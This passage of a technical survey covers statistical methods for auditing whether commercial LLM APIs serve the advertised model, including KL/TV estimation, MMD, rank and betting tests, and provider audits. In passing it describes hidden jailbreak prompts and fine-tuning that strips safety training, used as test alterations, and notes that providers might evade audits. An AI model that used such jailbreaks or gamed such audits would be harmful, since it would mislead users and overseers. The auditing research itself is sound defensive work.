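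People who report a KL usually give an error bar based on the spread of the sampled values, which is reasonable as long as rare, very large values contribute little. In *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, Lu and Ni (2026) compressed the weights of several open models and measured the KL separately for each sampled text. On two Qwen models, the probability of a KL above x fell roughly as x to the power −2.5 in the worst case and −12 in the best. With an exponent of −2.5, the variance is finite but can't be estimated reliably from a sample, so the error bar is unreliable too. These exponents are rough estimates because they come from the largest tenth of the values and from a few hundred texts per model, and they don't describe behavior rarer than one text in a few hundred.

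### One model on two serving programs

Price and colleagues compared vLLM and SGLang, and their result shows how much such a measurement depends on details that an auditor might not think to control. They had each program write 512 stories about a robot learning to paint. They then computed the probabilities P and Q that the two programs gave each story, and averaged |P − Q|/(P + Q) to get the total variation distance (TV) of 0.586 reported earlier. With 1,024 stories in total, Hoeffding's inequality puts the sampling error below about 0.04 at 95% confidence, so chance doesn't explain the distance.

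Serving programs have a built-in function that returns the probabilities of a finished text in one pass, but it does its arithmetic differently from the code that generates text. Price and colleagues therefore replayed each story. They made the program generate again, recorded its probabilities at each step, and then replaced the token it had picked with the next token of the story. Under replay, neither program gave zero probability to any of its own stories, and the probabilities matched those from the original generation to within about 0.004%.

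The built-in functions gave zero probability to 0.6% of vLLM's own stories and, as mentioned earlier, 37% of SGLang's. They changed the estimated TV only from 0.586 to 0.550, because two large errors offset each other. The false zeros raised scores to 1, while on the remaining stories the functions understated the differences between the programs. Repeating the queries wouldn't have helped, since the functions returned nearly identical values each time. An auditor can test for false zeros by scoring a model's own fresh outputs, none of which should have zero probability.

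Batch size, the number of texts that a program processes at once, also affects the result. Scoring the same stories gave 0.363 in batches of 256 and 0.423 in batches of 1,024. Price and colleagues compare both figures with the 0.586 from batches of 512. Part of the drop from 0.586 may have another cause, because their appendix says that the rescoring used the 100 most likely tokens and the original measurement used only 20. Both rescored figures used 100 tokens, so this difference doesn't explain the gap between them.

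The cutoff has a large effect because tiny numerical differences determine which token ranks 20th and which ranks 21st. One program then excludes a token that the other allows, and a 500-token story has many chances to contain such a token. A story that does gets a score of 1, even if the programs are otherwise very similar. With sampling from the top 5 tokens, these stories contributed 0.73 of the total TV of 0.86, and ordinary differences in probability contributed the other 0.13. With the top 100, these stories contributed 0.06 of a total of 0.45, and ordinary differences contributed 0.39. The total was still falling at 100, so Price and colleagues don't guess what it would be without a cutoff.

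In a separate run with 2,000-token stories, the TV was 0.677. But these stories took up so much memory that SGLang had to split them into smaller batches. The batches differed between writing and scoring, and SGLang gave zero probability to 52% of its own stories even under replay, so part of the 0.677 is scoring error.

The models' confidence seems to explain most of the gap between the coding prompt and the story. For both prompts, the difference between the two programs' log-probabilities for a sampled token had a standard deviation of about 0.09 × (1 − p), where p is the token's probability. Code is more predictable, with an average p of 0.70, compared with 0.54 for the story. This fits *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which found that probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied considerably across repeated runs on several kinds of chip, while those near 0 or 1 hardly varied. A log-probability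 error of 0.09 × (1 − p) is an error of about 0.09 × p × (1 − p) in the probability itself, which is largest at p = 0.5. Unlikely tokens therefore have small absolute errors but the largest relative errors, and KL and TV over whole texts depend on relative errors.

### Noise that looks like a difference

Repeated queries return slightly different probabilities, partly because of the batching effects described earlier. Another reason, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), is that providers are likely to send successive requests to different chips. The paper therefore treats each returned log-probability as a random draw.

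Positive and negative errors from this noise largely cancel in k1, but not in an estimate that can't be negative. If every token's probability carries independent noise of 2%, two sets of readings from one model will differ by a Rao–Blackwell KL of about 0.2 nats over 500 tokens, and by a TV of about 0.24. With noise of 0.03%, the TV is about 0.004. Price and colleagues found noise ranging from 0.03% to 2% in practice, so it can be harmless or make the measurement useless, depending on the server.

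Averaging repeated queries reduces the false TV. With 16 queries per position, it falls from 0.24 to about 0.06. Price and colleagues used this to separate noise from real differences. They compared routines for computing attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens. One pair of settings ran the same routine under different names, and another pair ran different routines. With single queries, they couldn't tell the pairs apart, because the probabilities varied by almost the same amount in both. With more repeats, the estimated TV for the first pair kept falling, as did the distance between a routine and itself, but the estimate for the second pair leveled off above zero. An auditor can likewise measure how far the reference model appears to be from itself and report that number next to the result.

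Lu and Ni measured such a noise floor for Qwen3-8B. Changing only the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, for example by splitting the model across two or four chips, produced differences of 0.17 to 0.22 nats per 768-token text. A measured difference of 0.2 nats between two deployments of this model is therefore no evidence that the model changed. Compressing Qwen3-8B to four bits per weight produced a far larger difference of 29.7 nats per 256-token text, and compressing the larger Qwen3-32B produced 193 nats. Both are values of KL(Q‖P), because the average is taken over texts from the original model. vLLM has a mode that removes the noise by fixing the order of additions, but it ran at 0.55 times the normal speed, and an outside auditor can't switch it on.

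Models that send each token through only a few of their subnetworks may be even noisier. Lu and Ni found that switching between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic changed 12% of the choices of subnetworks in one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

### Rounding errors

Even with noiseless models, rounding in the auditor's calculations can cause large relative errors when P and Q are nearly equal. Suppose P gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, and Q gives them 0.5001 and 0.4999. The KL is the sum of two terms, about −0.0001 and +0.0001, which nearly cancel and leave 0.00000002 nats. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers near ln 0.5 are 0.00000006 apart, so rounding the logarithms can introduce an error larger than the KL, and the computed value may be zero or negative.

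Amos (2026), in *On Numerical Issues of Divergences Between Nearly Equal Distributions*, traces the errors in all the estimators above and proposes two changes. The first is to subtract the models' logits (raw scores) from each other before converting them to log-probabilities, because rounding can make two slightly different log-probabilities equal. The second is to add Q(v) − P(v) to each token's term in the KL sum. These additions total zero, so they don't change the sum. Each term becomes P(v) times k3 for that token, which is never negative, so the terms no longer cancel each other.

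k3 has a rounding problem of its own. For a log-ratio of 10^−8 its true value is 5 × 10^−17, but 32-bit arithmetic returns zero, because r − 1 and ln r come out the same. Amos computes it from a series that starts with half the squared log-ratio. The new formulas have limits: some of them overflow when the models are far apart, and none can recover a difference that rounding has already removed from the logits.

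Rounding to 32 bits matters little for most audits, because errors of 10^−8 nats per token are far below a noise floor of 0.2 nats per text. Rounding errors are much larger in the 16-bit format that many models use. Numbers near 5 are 0.03 apart in that format, so a log-probability of −5 can be off by 0.016 nats. Auditors should convert logits to 32 bits before doing anything else with them.

### The case for total variation distance

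Price and colleagues argue that auditors should report TV instead of KL, mainly because KL becomes infinite as soon as one program excludes a token that the other allows. Researchers sometimes replace the zero probabilities with a small constant, but then the estimate depends on the constant. In the vLLM–SGLang comparison, where excluded tokens affected about 29% of the stories, changing the constant from one in a million to one in a trillion would raise the estimated KL by about 4 nats.

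A second reason to use TV is that its sampling error depends only on the number of texts. The analysis of the Rao–Blackwell estimator assumes that the log-ratio has finite variance, but Price and colleagues object that this variance can be very large or infinite. TV also has a concrete meaning for users. If it is 0.01, one can pair the two models' outputs so that they are identical 99% of the time.

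The main drawback of TV, which Price and colleagues acknowledge, is that it barely increases once two models are easy to tell apart. The two compressed Qwen models differed from their originals by 29.7 and 193 nats per text. TV was almost certainly close to 1 for both, even though the second change was more than six times as large when measured by per-token KL. TV also approaches 1 for small but persistent differences if the texts are long enough. An auditor can avoid this by comparing only the first 50 or 100 tokens of each answer, but will then miss differences that appear later.

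## Experiments that detect known changes from text alone

When a service returns no probabilities, an auditor can compare only text. To learn what tests on text can detect, researchers alter a model, draw answers from both versions and repeat the test many times. Because they know the versions differ, the share of repetitions in which the test reports a difference is its power. They usually don't know how large the difference is in nats or in total variation distance (TV), so these experiments show how often a test detects a change but not how accurately it measures the change's size.

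### Maximum mean discrepancy

The test that most later studies use as their point of comparison comes from Gao and colleagues. It is based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar answers are within each model with how similar they are between the models. For a similarity score k, known as a kernel, it is

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are independent answers from P, and z and z′ are independent answers from Q, all to the same prompt. If P = Q, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. If there are several prompts, the auditor averages the MMD over them.

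The kernel determines which differences the test can find. Gao and colleagues use a Hamming kernel, the share of positions at which two answers have the same token. "The cat sat down" and "The dog sat down" match at three of four positions, so they score 0.75. A kernel that gives 1 to identical answers and 0 to all others would reveal any difference with enough samples, but a few hundred long answers rarely include two that match.

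With this kernel, the MMD is the squared difference between the probabilities that P and Q give a token at a position, summed over all tokens and averaged over positions. The test therefore cannot detect changes that affect only how tokens combine. For example, suppose P outputs "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and Q outputs "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. Both models give "yes" probability 1/2 at each position, so the MMD is zero, although the TV is 1. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because the usual alterations of language models change the probabilities at individual positions.

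The auditor can use a permutation test to judge whether an estimated MMD is larger than chance would produce. This involves pooling the answers from both models, splitting them at random into two groups and recomputing the MMD, repeating this about a thousand times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an MMD at least as large as the original estimate. The test keeps the false-positive rate at the chosen level without any assumptions about the text.

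### How often the test detects an altered model

Gao and colleagues tried the test on five models: Mistral 7B and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 and 3.1. They compared each full-precision model with altered versions that stored their weights in 4, 8 or 16 bits, or added a watermark, a slight bias in the choice of tokens that lets a provider recognize its own text. Each of 25 prompts asked the model to continue a random 100-character passage from Wikipedia in one of five languages. The models generated answers of up to 50 tokens at temperature 1.

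The median power across the alterations was 77.4% at a false-positive rate of 5%, with an average of 10 answers per prompt from each model, or 250 in total. Tests that depend on exact repeats of an answer did worse and lost power quickly as the answers grew from 1 token to 50. One of these tests used the same formula as Chan and colleagues' statistic Z.

The MMD test detected 16-bit weights much less reliably than the other alterations. Many auditors won't mind, since models are commonly run at 16-bit precision, and Gao and colleagues treat 16-bit versions as faithful when they audit commercial services.

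The test often detected even light fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of either Wikipedia passages or computer code, at a low learning rate. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), the test had more than 50% power for both models, although all the test prompts came from Wikipedia. An auditor may therefore be able to detect an update without knowing its purpose.

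Replacing the whole model is even easier to detect. Because different models split text into different tokens, Gao and colleagues compared characters instead, which lowers the test's power. Among 13 models, the test still detected every replacement in every trial, except for some within the Llama family. Its power was 75% for Llama 3.1 8B against 70B, and 76% for Llama 3 8B against Llama 3.1 8B.

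### Smaller changes and partial replacement

A test with a median power of 77.4% can still miss some alterations almost every time. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran the MMD test on Llama models with 8-bit weights, using the same kind of prompts, answer length and temperature. On a smaller model, the power never exceeded 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, the rate at which the test raises false alarms when nothing has changed.

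The test did better on larger models, but its power fell to about 0.05 when Cai and colleagues mixed in answers from the original model, so that only 20% came from the 8-bit version. If a fraction q of the answers come from the altered model, every difference in probability is multiplied by q. The MMD uses the squares of these differences, so it is multiplied by q². At 20%, the MMD is only 4% of its value without mixing. Chance variation in the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of answers, so the auditor needs about 25 times as many answers for the same power.

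Cai and colleagues found that classifiers did about as well as chance at telling a model's answers from those of its compressed version. They trained four kinds of classifier on 10,000 answers from each version and tested them on 1,000 more from each. Across eight compressed models, accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%. Other researchers had earlier used the same approach to reach about 98% accuracy on unrelated models and 80% on larger and smaller models of one series. However, a classifier judges one answer at a time, and 2,000 test answers are too few to distinguish a true accuracy of 51% from chance. A test that pools hundreds of answers can detect a difference too small to detect in any single one.

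Benchmark scores revealed little either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. Gemma 2 9B scored 71.9% in both versions.

### Ranking one answer per prompt

An auditor who has the reference model's weights can use them to learn more from P's text. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) request one answer from P for each of 100 prompts and draw 100 answers per prompt from Q on their own hardware.

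They then score every answer using Q. At each position, Q orders all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that the answer contains. The auditor finds where P's answer falls among Q's 100 answers to the same prompt, as a number r from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest). If P = Q, every place is equally likely, so the 100 values of r should be spread evenly. If P often picks tokens that Q ranks low, they pile up near 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the unevenness by sorting the n values and comparing them with evenly spaced points:

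ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

The auditor can use real users' questions and never has to repeat one, so the requests look like ordinary traffic. A provider that answers suspected audits with the genuine model would have trouble recognizing these requests. However, the test can miss a difference if P's answers score unusually high on half of the prompts and unusually low on the other half, because the pooled values can still look even.

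Zhu and colleagues compared this test with MMD, giving each 100 answers from P. MMD used 10 answers to each of 10 prompts, fewer than the 250 answers that Gao and colleagues used. The answers were sampled at temperature 0.5 and were up to 30 tokens long. In each experiment, Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers from the altered model between 0 and 100% and averaged the power over these shares. On this measure, a useless test scores about 0.05, and a test that detects a change only when more than 40% of the answers come from the altered model scores about 0.6.

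| Altered model | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit weights | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit weights | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit weights | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit weights | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit weights | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit weights | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B, hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.892 to 0.895 | 0.766 to 0.802 |
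| Gemma 2 9B, hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.858 to 0.893 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

Both tests easily detected a hidden instruction that makes a model ignore its safety training, but mostly missed 8-bit weights. The rank test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data.

The MMD test can also reject because of trivial differences. One hosted copy of Mistral 7B left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position, and the test rejected in every trial. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, it rejected in 21% of trials.

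### Betting on a shift in behavior

A company that updates its model may care only whether the answers have become more toxic, not whether the wording has changed. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) test for a shift in a score between 0 and 1 that another program gives each answer.

Their test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and sends the same prompt to both models. Before seeing the scores, the auditor chooses a function φ that gives each possible score a value between −c and c, where c is below 1/2. The wealth is then multiplied by

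1 + φ(score of Q's answer) − φ(score of P's answer)

If the two models' scores have the same distribution, this factor averages exactly 1, so no choice of φ increases the expected wealth. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. An auditor who reports a change when it reaches 20 therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 5%, even if they check after every prompt and stop at any time. Most other tests lose their guarantee if the auditor checks repeatedly and stops at the first significant result. Richter and colleagues train a small neural network on the earlier scores to choose φ.

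In the recurring example, Q complies with a risky request 10% of the time and P complies 50% of the time. Suppose φ is 0.4 for a refusal and −0.4 for compliance. The wealth grows by a factor of 1.8 when Q refuses and P complies, which happens 45% of the time. It shrinks to a fifth when Q complies and P refuses, which happens 5% of the time. Otherwise it stays the same. The natural logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.184 per prompt on average, so the wealth reaches 20 after about 16 prompts. A real test takes longer because it first has to learn a good φ.

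To allow for small changes, Richter and colleagues divide every factor by e^ε, where ε is the tolerance. The false-positive guarantee then covers every pair of models at distance ε or less. The distance is the largest gap between the two models' averages of φ, over all allowed functions φ. It is always smaller than the TV between the scores, so a rejection at tolerance ε also shows that the TV between the full texts is above ε.

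The test may never detect a change somewhat larger than ε, though. In the example, the distance is 0.32 for c = 0.4, but the logarithm of the wealth grows by only 0.184 − ε per prompt, so at a tolerance of 0.25 the wealth would shrink on average. Richter and colleagues therefore guarantee detection only if the learned bets' average gain per prompt, before ε is subtracted, is larger than ε.

In their first experiment, they removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B by fine-tuning and saved ten checkpoints of each. They scored the toxicity of the models' replies to prompts chosen to provoke it. With no tolerance, the test detected the least altered Llama checkpoints almost 80% of the time using 2,000 prompts. It needed only a few hundred prompts to detect the most altered ones. When they compared each original model with itself, the false positive rate stayed below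 5% over 4,000 prompts.

Richter and colleagues also suggest ways to choose ε. Changing Llama's sampling settings moved its toxicity scores by 0.0038, and a publicly available uncensored version differed from the original by 0.076. An auditor who tolerates only the effect of new sampling settings would set ε to 0.0038. At that tolerance, the test detected all five versions of Llama they had fine-tuned on harmless tasks. The most toxic of these, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than the uncensored model.

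A second experiment used an ε of 0.0072, the shift in translation quality from adding worked examples to Llama's prompts. It compared Llama with Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model that translates far better. The test detected the difference in nearly every run after 100 prompts.

### Questions with only a few possible answers

Tests need fewer samples when there are fewer possible outputs, so an auditor can save requests by asking the model to choose from a short list. The auditor could ask for a random number, for example, since each language model tends to favor certain numbers.

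Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, built a test from five such questions about letters, numbers, colors and the like. They ask each question 50 times and use Pearson's chi-squared test to compare the counts with 1,000 stored answers from the genuine model. They then combine the five p-values with a formula that gives most weight to the smallest, so one question with a very small p-value is enough to detect a change. For example, if one question has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined value is about 0.005.

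Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 current models with another, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. They report detailed accuracy for four of the models. With 50 answers per question, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time for each of the four, and each audit cost at most five cents. With 10 answers per question, it was correct 97.8% of the time for a DeepSeek model and 91.5% for GLM-5.3.

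These experiments replaced one model with another, which even MMD usually detects, so the results don't show that five questions would be enough to detect 8-bit weights. Miao and colleagues also found that the test could reject when the model was the same but its configuration, which includes the system prompt and sampling settings, had changed.

### Prompts with nearly tied tokens

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to the shortest possible answers, one token each, at a temperature close to zero. They first ask which prompts and temperatures make a small change in the weights easiest to detect.

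Suppose an update shifts the logit (raw score) of each token v by a small amount Δᵥ. The signal-to-noise ratio of one sampled token is then

SNR² = Var(Δ) / T²

where T is the temperature and the variance is over tokens drawn from the model at that temperature. Chauvin and colleagues write it as hᵀJᵀΣJh/T², where h is the change in the weights, J describes how the logits respond to the weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the token choice. The variance appears because raising all the logits equally changes no probabilities. With n sampled tokens, the power of the best possible test at a 5% false-positive rate is approximately the probability that a standard normal variable is below √n × SNR − 1.64.

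Lowering the temperature T has two opposing effects on the ratio. Dividing by T² raises it, but the model also concentrates on its top token, which reduces the variance and so lowers it. If one token is clearly ahead, the variance shrinks faster than T² and the ratio falls to zero, because the model gives the same answer before and after the update. If two tokens are tied for first place, each keeps a probability of one half, so the variance stays the same and the ratio grows without limit.

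The table uses the formula to estimate how many answers are needed for 90% power when a model chooses between two tokens and an update moves their logits apart by 0.01.

| Temperature | Tokens tied | Logits 1 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340,000 | 440,000 |
| 0.1 | 3,400 | 19 million |
| 0.01 | 34 | 10^44 |

With 16-bit rounding, logits between 16 and 32 can differ only in steps of 0.125, so exact ties are common when they should otherwise be almost impossible. When the top tokens tie, noise from the server determines which one is chosen, so the answer varies even at temperature zero.

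The method, called B3IT, finds such prompts by trial and error. The auditor sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that give more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues tried 20,000 prompts per model and found between 105 and 1,182 that qualified. The auditor records 50 answers to each of five of these prompts. To check for changes later, the auditor sends each prompt three more times and compares the answer frequencies with those recorded earlier. An update usually breaks the tie between tokens, so one token then dominates the answers.

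Three answers to one prompt are weak evidence because, when two tokens are tied, all three answers match a quarter of the time. This would happen on all five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks. An auditor who checks every hour would still get about nine false alarms a year, compared with more than 400 at a false-positive rate of 5%.

B3IT requires a temperature at or near zero, so it can't work as designed on the Claude models that reject temperature settings. It also requires the first token the model produces, which some services hide along with the rest of the model's reasoning.

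### Text compared with log-probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on TinyChange, a benchmark from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. TinyChange makes dozens of altered copies of an open model by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to the weights. The smallest changes include a single training step on one conversation. The score is the probability that a test's statistic is higher for an altered copy than for the original (the AUC), so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

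On nine models with up to 9 billion parameters, B3IT scored 0.9. Running it every hour for a year would cost $2.20 at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. At about the same cost, the best earlier text-only method, MMD at temperature zero, scored 0.61. MMD reached 0.88 only at $67 a year. When the change was a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT still scored 0.87.

*Log Probability Tracking* had already obtained similar sensitivity by reading probabilities. Its method sends the letter "x", requests one token, and records the log-probabilities the service lists for the most likely tokens. It averages ten readings from before a possible change and ten from after, then runs a permutation test on the average gap per token. This table shows the results on five models and the cost of collecting one new sample per prompt every hour for a year.

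| Method | AUC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD, 25 prompts, 50 tokens | 0.670 | $146 |

The two papers used different models and ranges of changes and calculated costs differently, so their figures are only comparable within each paper. The gap between log-probabilities and algebra questions is within the margin of error when averaged over all changes, but it is clearer for the smallest ones. Log-probabilities reliably revealed the deletion of one weight in 1,024, while one in 16 had to be deleted before the algebra questions reliably revealed the change, and half of all weights before MMD did.

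All the methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as much as a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

### Why detection doesn't measure size

With enough samples, a test can reject equality even when the change is tiny, and its p-value doesn't measure the size of the change. If Q complies with 2 of 20 risky requests and P complies with 10 of 20, the p-value is about 0.014. If the rates are 10% and 10.5%, with 100,000 answers from each model, the p-value is about 0.0002, which is stronger evidence of a much smaller change.

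Sensitive prompts widen this gap. In the example with two tied tokens, moving the logits apart by 0.01 changes the probabilities at temperature 1 from 0.5 each to 0.5025 and 0.4975, a TV of 0.0025 for that token. At a temperature of 0.001, the model outputs one of the two tokens almost every time, and the TV is 0.5. B3IT can therefore raise a correct alarm about an update that no user at ordinary settings would notice. Because such alarms don't show what changed, *Log Probability Tracking* proposes using them to decide when to run a more thorough audit.

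One way to measure the size of a difference is to report the MMD itself rather than its p-value. Gao and colleagues used the MMD to compare 13 models and found that models from one family were usually closer to each other than to models of similar size from other families. But the MMD understates large differences. On a single prompt, the TV is at least √(MMD/2), so an MMD of 0.03 shows only that the TV is at least 0.12. Gao and colleagues measured an average MMD of about 0.03 between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, two unrelated models whose 50-token answers probably have a TV close to 1.

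The MMD is also a rough guide to whether a model has become better or worse. On programming problems, it explained about 39% of the variance in the accuracy gap between pairs of hosted or compressed models. Some pairs had a large MMD but almost equal accuracy because both models failed nearly every problem, in different ways.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and Van Der Schaar, 2025) reports each p-value with an effect size calculated from how similar the answers are in meaning. Similarity in meaning is closer to what users care about than matching characters, but the effect size depends on how the auditor measures it. Richter and colleagues' tolerance is the easiest to interpret, because a rejection shows that a chosen behavior has shifted by more than a stated amount.

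### What the auditor can say when a test doesn't reject

How much an auditor learns from a non-rejection depends on the test's power against the changes the auditor is worried about. Suppose the auditor thinks a service is equally likely to run the original model or an altered one, and the test has 77% power against that alteration. If the test doesn't reject, the probability that the model is altered falls from 50% to about 19%. If the auditor is instead worried about 8-bit weights, on a model where the test has 5% power against them, the probability stays at 50%.

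An auditor with the reference weights can measure the test's power before the audit by making altered copies, as the researchers above did, and running the test on them with the same prompts, settings and number of answers. If the audit does not reject the null hypothesis, the auditor can say how often the test would have detected changes like those, but not how often it would have detected other kinds. Richter and colleagues warn that their test is not designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors, which may never show up on ordinary prompts.

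Even with a tolerance ε, Richter and colleagues' test can fail to reject either because the distance is below ε or because the auditor stopped too early. To show that a behavior has changed little, the auditor needs a confidence interval for the difference. If both models refuse 300 of 1,000 requests, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that their refusal rates on that prompt distribution differ by at most 6.1 percentage points. Reducing that bound to one point takes about 37,000 answers from each model.

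## Audits of commercial model services

Researchers who alter a model themselves know when a test has given the right answer. Only the provider of a commercial service knows what is running, so an auditor who finds a difference has to work out what caused it.

### Llama models from nine companies

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied their MMD test to 31 endpoints run by nine companies. An endpoint is one model offered by one company, and each was supposed to serve one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints.

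Gao and colleagues used a lenient rule to flag endpoints. They compared each endpoint with Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision, and counted a failure only if the test rejected equality with both at the 1% level. They repeated this on ten samples and flagged an endpoint if at least half of the samples failed. If all 31 endpoints had been faithful, the rule would have flagged fewer than one by chance, on average.

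Perplexity failed on all four of its endpoints, Amazon Bedrock on three of four, Groq on two of four, Fireworks on one of four and Replicate on one of two. The endpoints from Azure, Deepinfra, Together and Anyscale all passed. Only two companies had disclosed anything that could change the output: Fireworks reused stored answers for similar requests, and Together compressed weights. Since Together passed every test, either the endpoints in the audit were not compressed or the test missed the compression. (Liang, one of the three authors, co-founded Together. The paper states that no provider knew of the results before publication.)

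The number of endpoints flagged depended on the choice of prompts. Gao and colleagues asked all endpoints to continue Wikipedia passages, and also gave the 8B models programming problems and general chat requests. Three of the 11 flagged endpoints passed on Wikipedia and failed only on code or chat. The 70B models never received those prompts, so the audit may have missed similar differences in them.

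Some differences were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, the MMD between Perplexity's Llama 3 8B and Meta's weights was 0.03, about the same as between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. This doesn't show that Perplexity had swapped in another model. In one published example, where the prompt breaks off in the middle of a book's title, all three of Perplexity's continuations give the same publisher and year, while those from Meta's weights vary. A temperature lower than the one requested would have this effect, but so would other changes, and the auditor can't tell from the text which one caused it.

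Each audit cost less than a dollar, and for the cheapest endpoint all three sets of prompts together cost less than two cents.

### One model from several providers

Gateways such as OpenRouter forward a customer's requests to many hosting companies, so customers can easily buy the same model from several of them. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared the same model across hosts using IRIS, an audit that prompts a model for short random strings, such as 16 bits or eight digits. Like the five-question test of Miao and colleagues, IRIS relies on each model's own biases in such answers.

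One audit used three open models and fixed which company answered each request. With about 80 replies per company and type of string, it trained a classifier to tell the companies in each pair apart. The classifier succeeded for 14 of 15 pairs, with scores from 0.67 to 1.00 (AUC, where 0.5 is guessing). The lowest of these scores is almost four standard errors above 0.5, so the number of comparisons doesn't explain the result.

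| Model | Providers and stated precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Novita (16-bit), WandB (16-bit) | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepInfra (8-bit), Together (8-bit) | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepInfra (4-bit), Novita (8-bit) | 0.97 |
| Mistral Nemo | DeepInfra (8-bit), DekaLLM (8-bit) | 1.00 |

The last row shows that stated precision can't be the only cause. Zhang and colleagues attribute differences like this one to the low-level code that runs the model, but they could not inspect that code.

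The results of 11 of 31 and 14 of 15 do not show that hosting became less faithful between 2024 and 2026. Gao and colleagues compared endpoints with Meta's weights, while Zhang and colleagues compared providers with one another, so a single odd provider could account for several pairs. Their test also detects differences that many customers would accept. The comparison of vLLM and SGLang showed that identical weights can produce measurably different text on different software.

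Some unofficial resellers, known as shadow APIs, replace the advertised model with a different one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that about 46% of shadow API endpoints failed a check of the model's identity. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

### Setting the number of requests in advance

Most audits use a fixed number of requests, which may be too many for an easy case and too few for a hard one. IRIS estimates how many requests it needs before contacting the suspect service. The auditor collects random strings from a trusted copy of the reference model and from a library of possible substitutes. A classifier learns to recognize each model from features such as how often a symbol appears and how long it repeats. Each reply's score is the negative natural log of the probability the classifier assigns to the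 reference model, so a high score means the reply is unusual for that model.

If the service has replaced the model on every request, the auditor can average the scores of m replies. The probability of a ranking error, in which a set of genuine replies looks more suspicious than a set from the substitute, falls exponentially with m:

error ≈ e^(c − I·m)

The auditor estimates c and I from a pilot with up to four replies per set, and then needs m = (c − ln δ)/I requests to reach a target error δ. If the error is 20% with one reply and 10% with two, each further reply halves it, so six replies bring it below 1%. Small pilots tend to overestimate I slightly, so IRIS uses a cautious lower estimate.

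Zhang and colleagues tested this idea on 30 pairs of Qwen3 models, with an average of about nine requests per pair. When they used a pilot to give the harder pairs more requests, 87% of the pairs reached the target, compared with 73% when every pair got the same number.

### Why dilution costs 1/ε or 1/ε²

Suppose the service sends only a fraction ε of its requests to a substitute R and answers the rest with the reference model Q. The auditor then samples from the mixture

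P = (1 − ε)Q + εR

IRIS counts "tells", which are replies whose score exceeds a threshold, because an average score would hide a few odd replies among many normal ones. If Q produces a tell with probability a and R with probability b, a service that takes a fraction ε of its replies from R and the rest from Q produces one with probability a + ε(b − a).

In the easy case, the substitute often gives replies that the reference almost never gives. Then a is close to zero, and one tell is enough to raise an alarm. The probability that m replies contain no tell is (1 − εb)^m, which is at most e^(−εbm). To keep it below δ, the auditor needs

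m = ln(1/δ) / (εb)

requests. The cost is proportional to 1/ε, so halving the diluted share doubles the number of requests.

When the reference also produces tells, the auditor has to recognize an excess. The expected excess in m replies is mε(b − a), while the number of tells varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √(m·a(1 − a)). For a false-positive rate of 5% and power of 95%, the excess must be about 3.3 standard deviations, which requires

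m ≈ 10.8 × a(1 − a) / [ε²(b − a)²]

Halving the diluted share quadruples the number of samples needed. The table uses a 5% chance of a miss and a gap of 0.5 between b and a in both cases.

| Share of requests replaced | No tells from Q (a = 0, b = 0.5) | Overlap (a = 0.2, b = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 77 |
| 10% | 60 | 690 |
| 1% | 600 | 69,000 |

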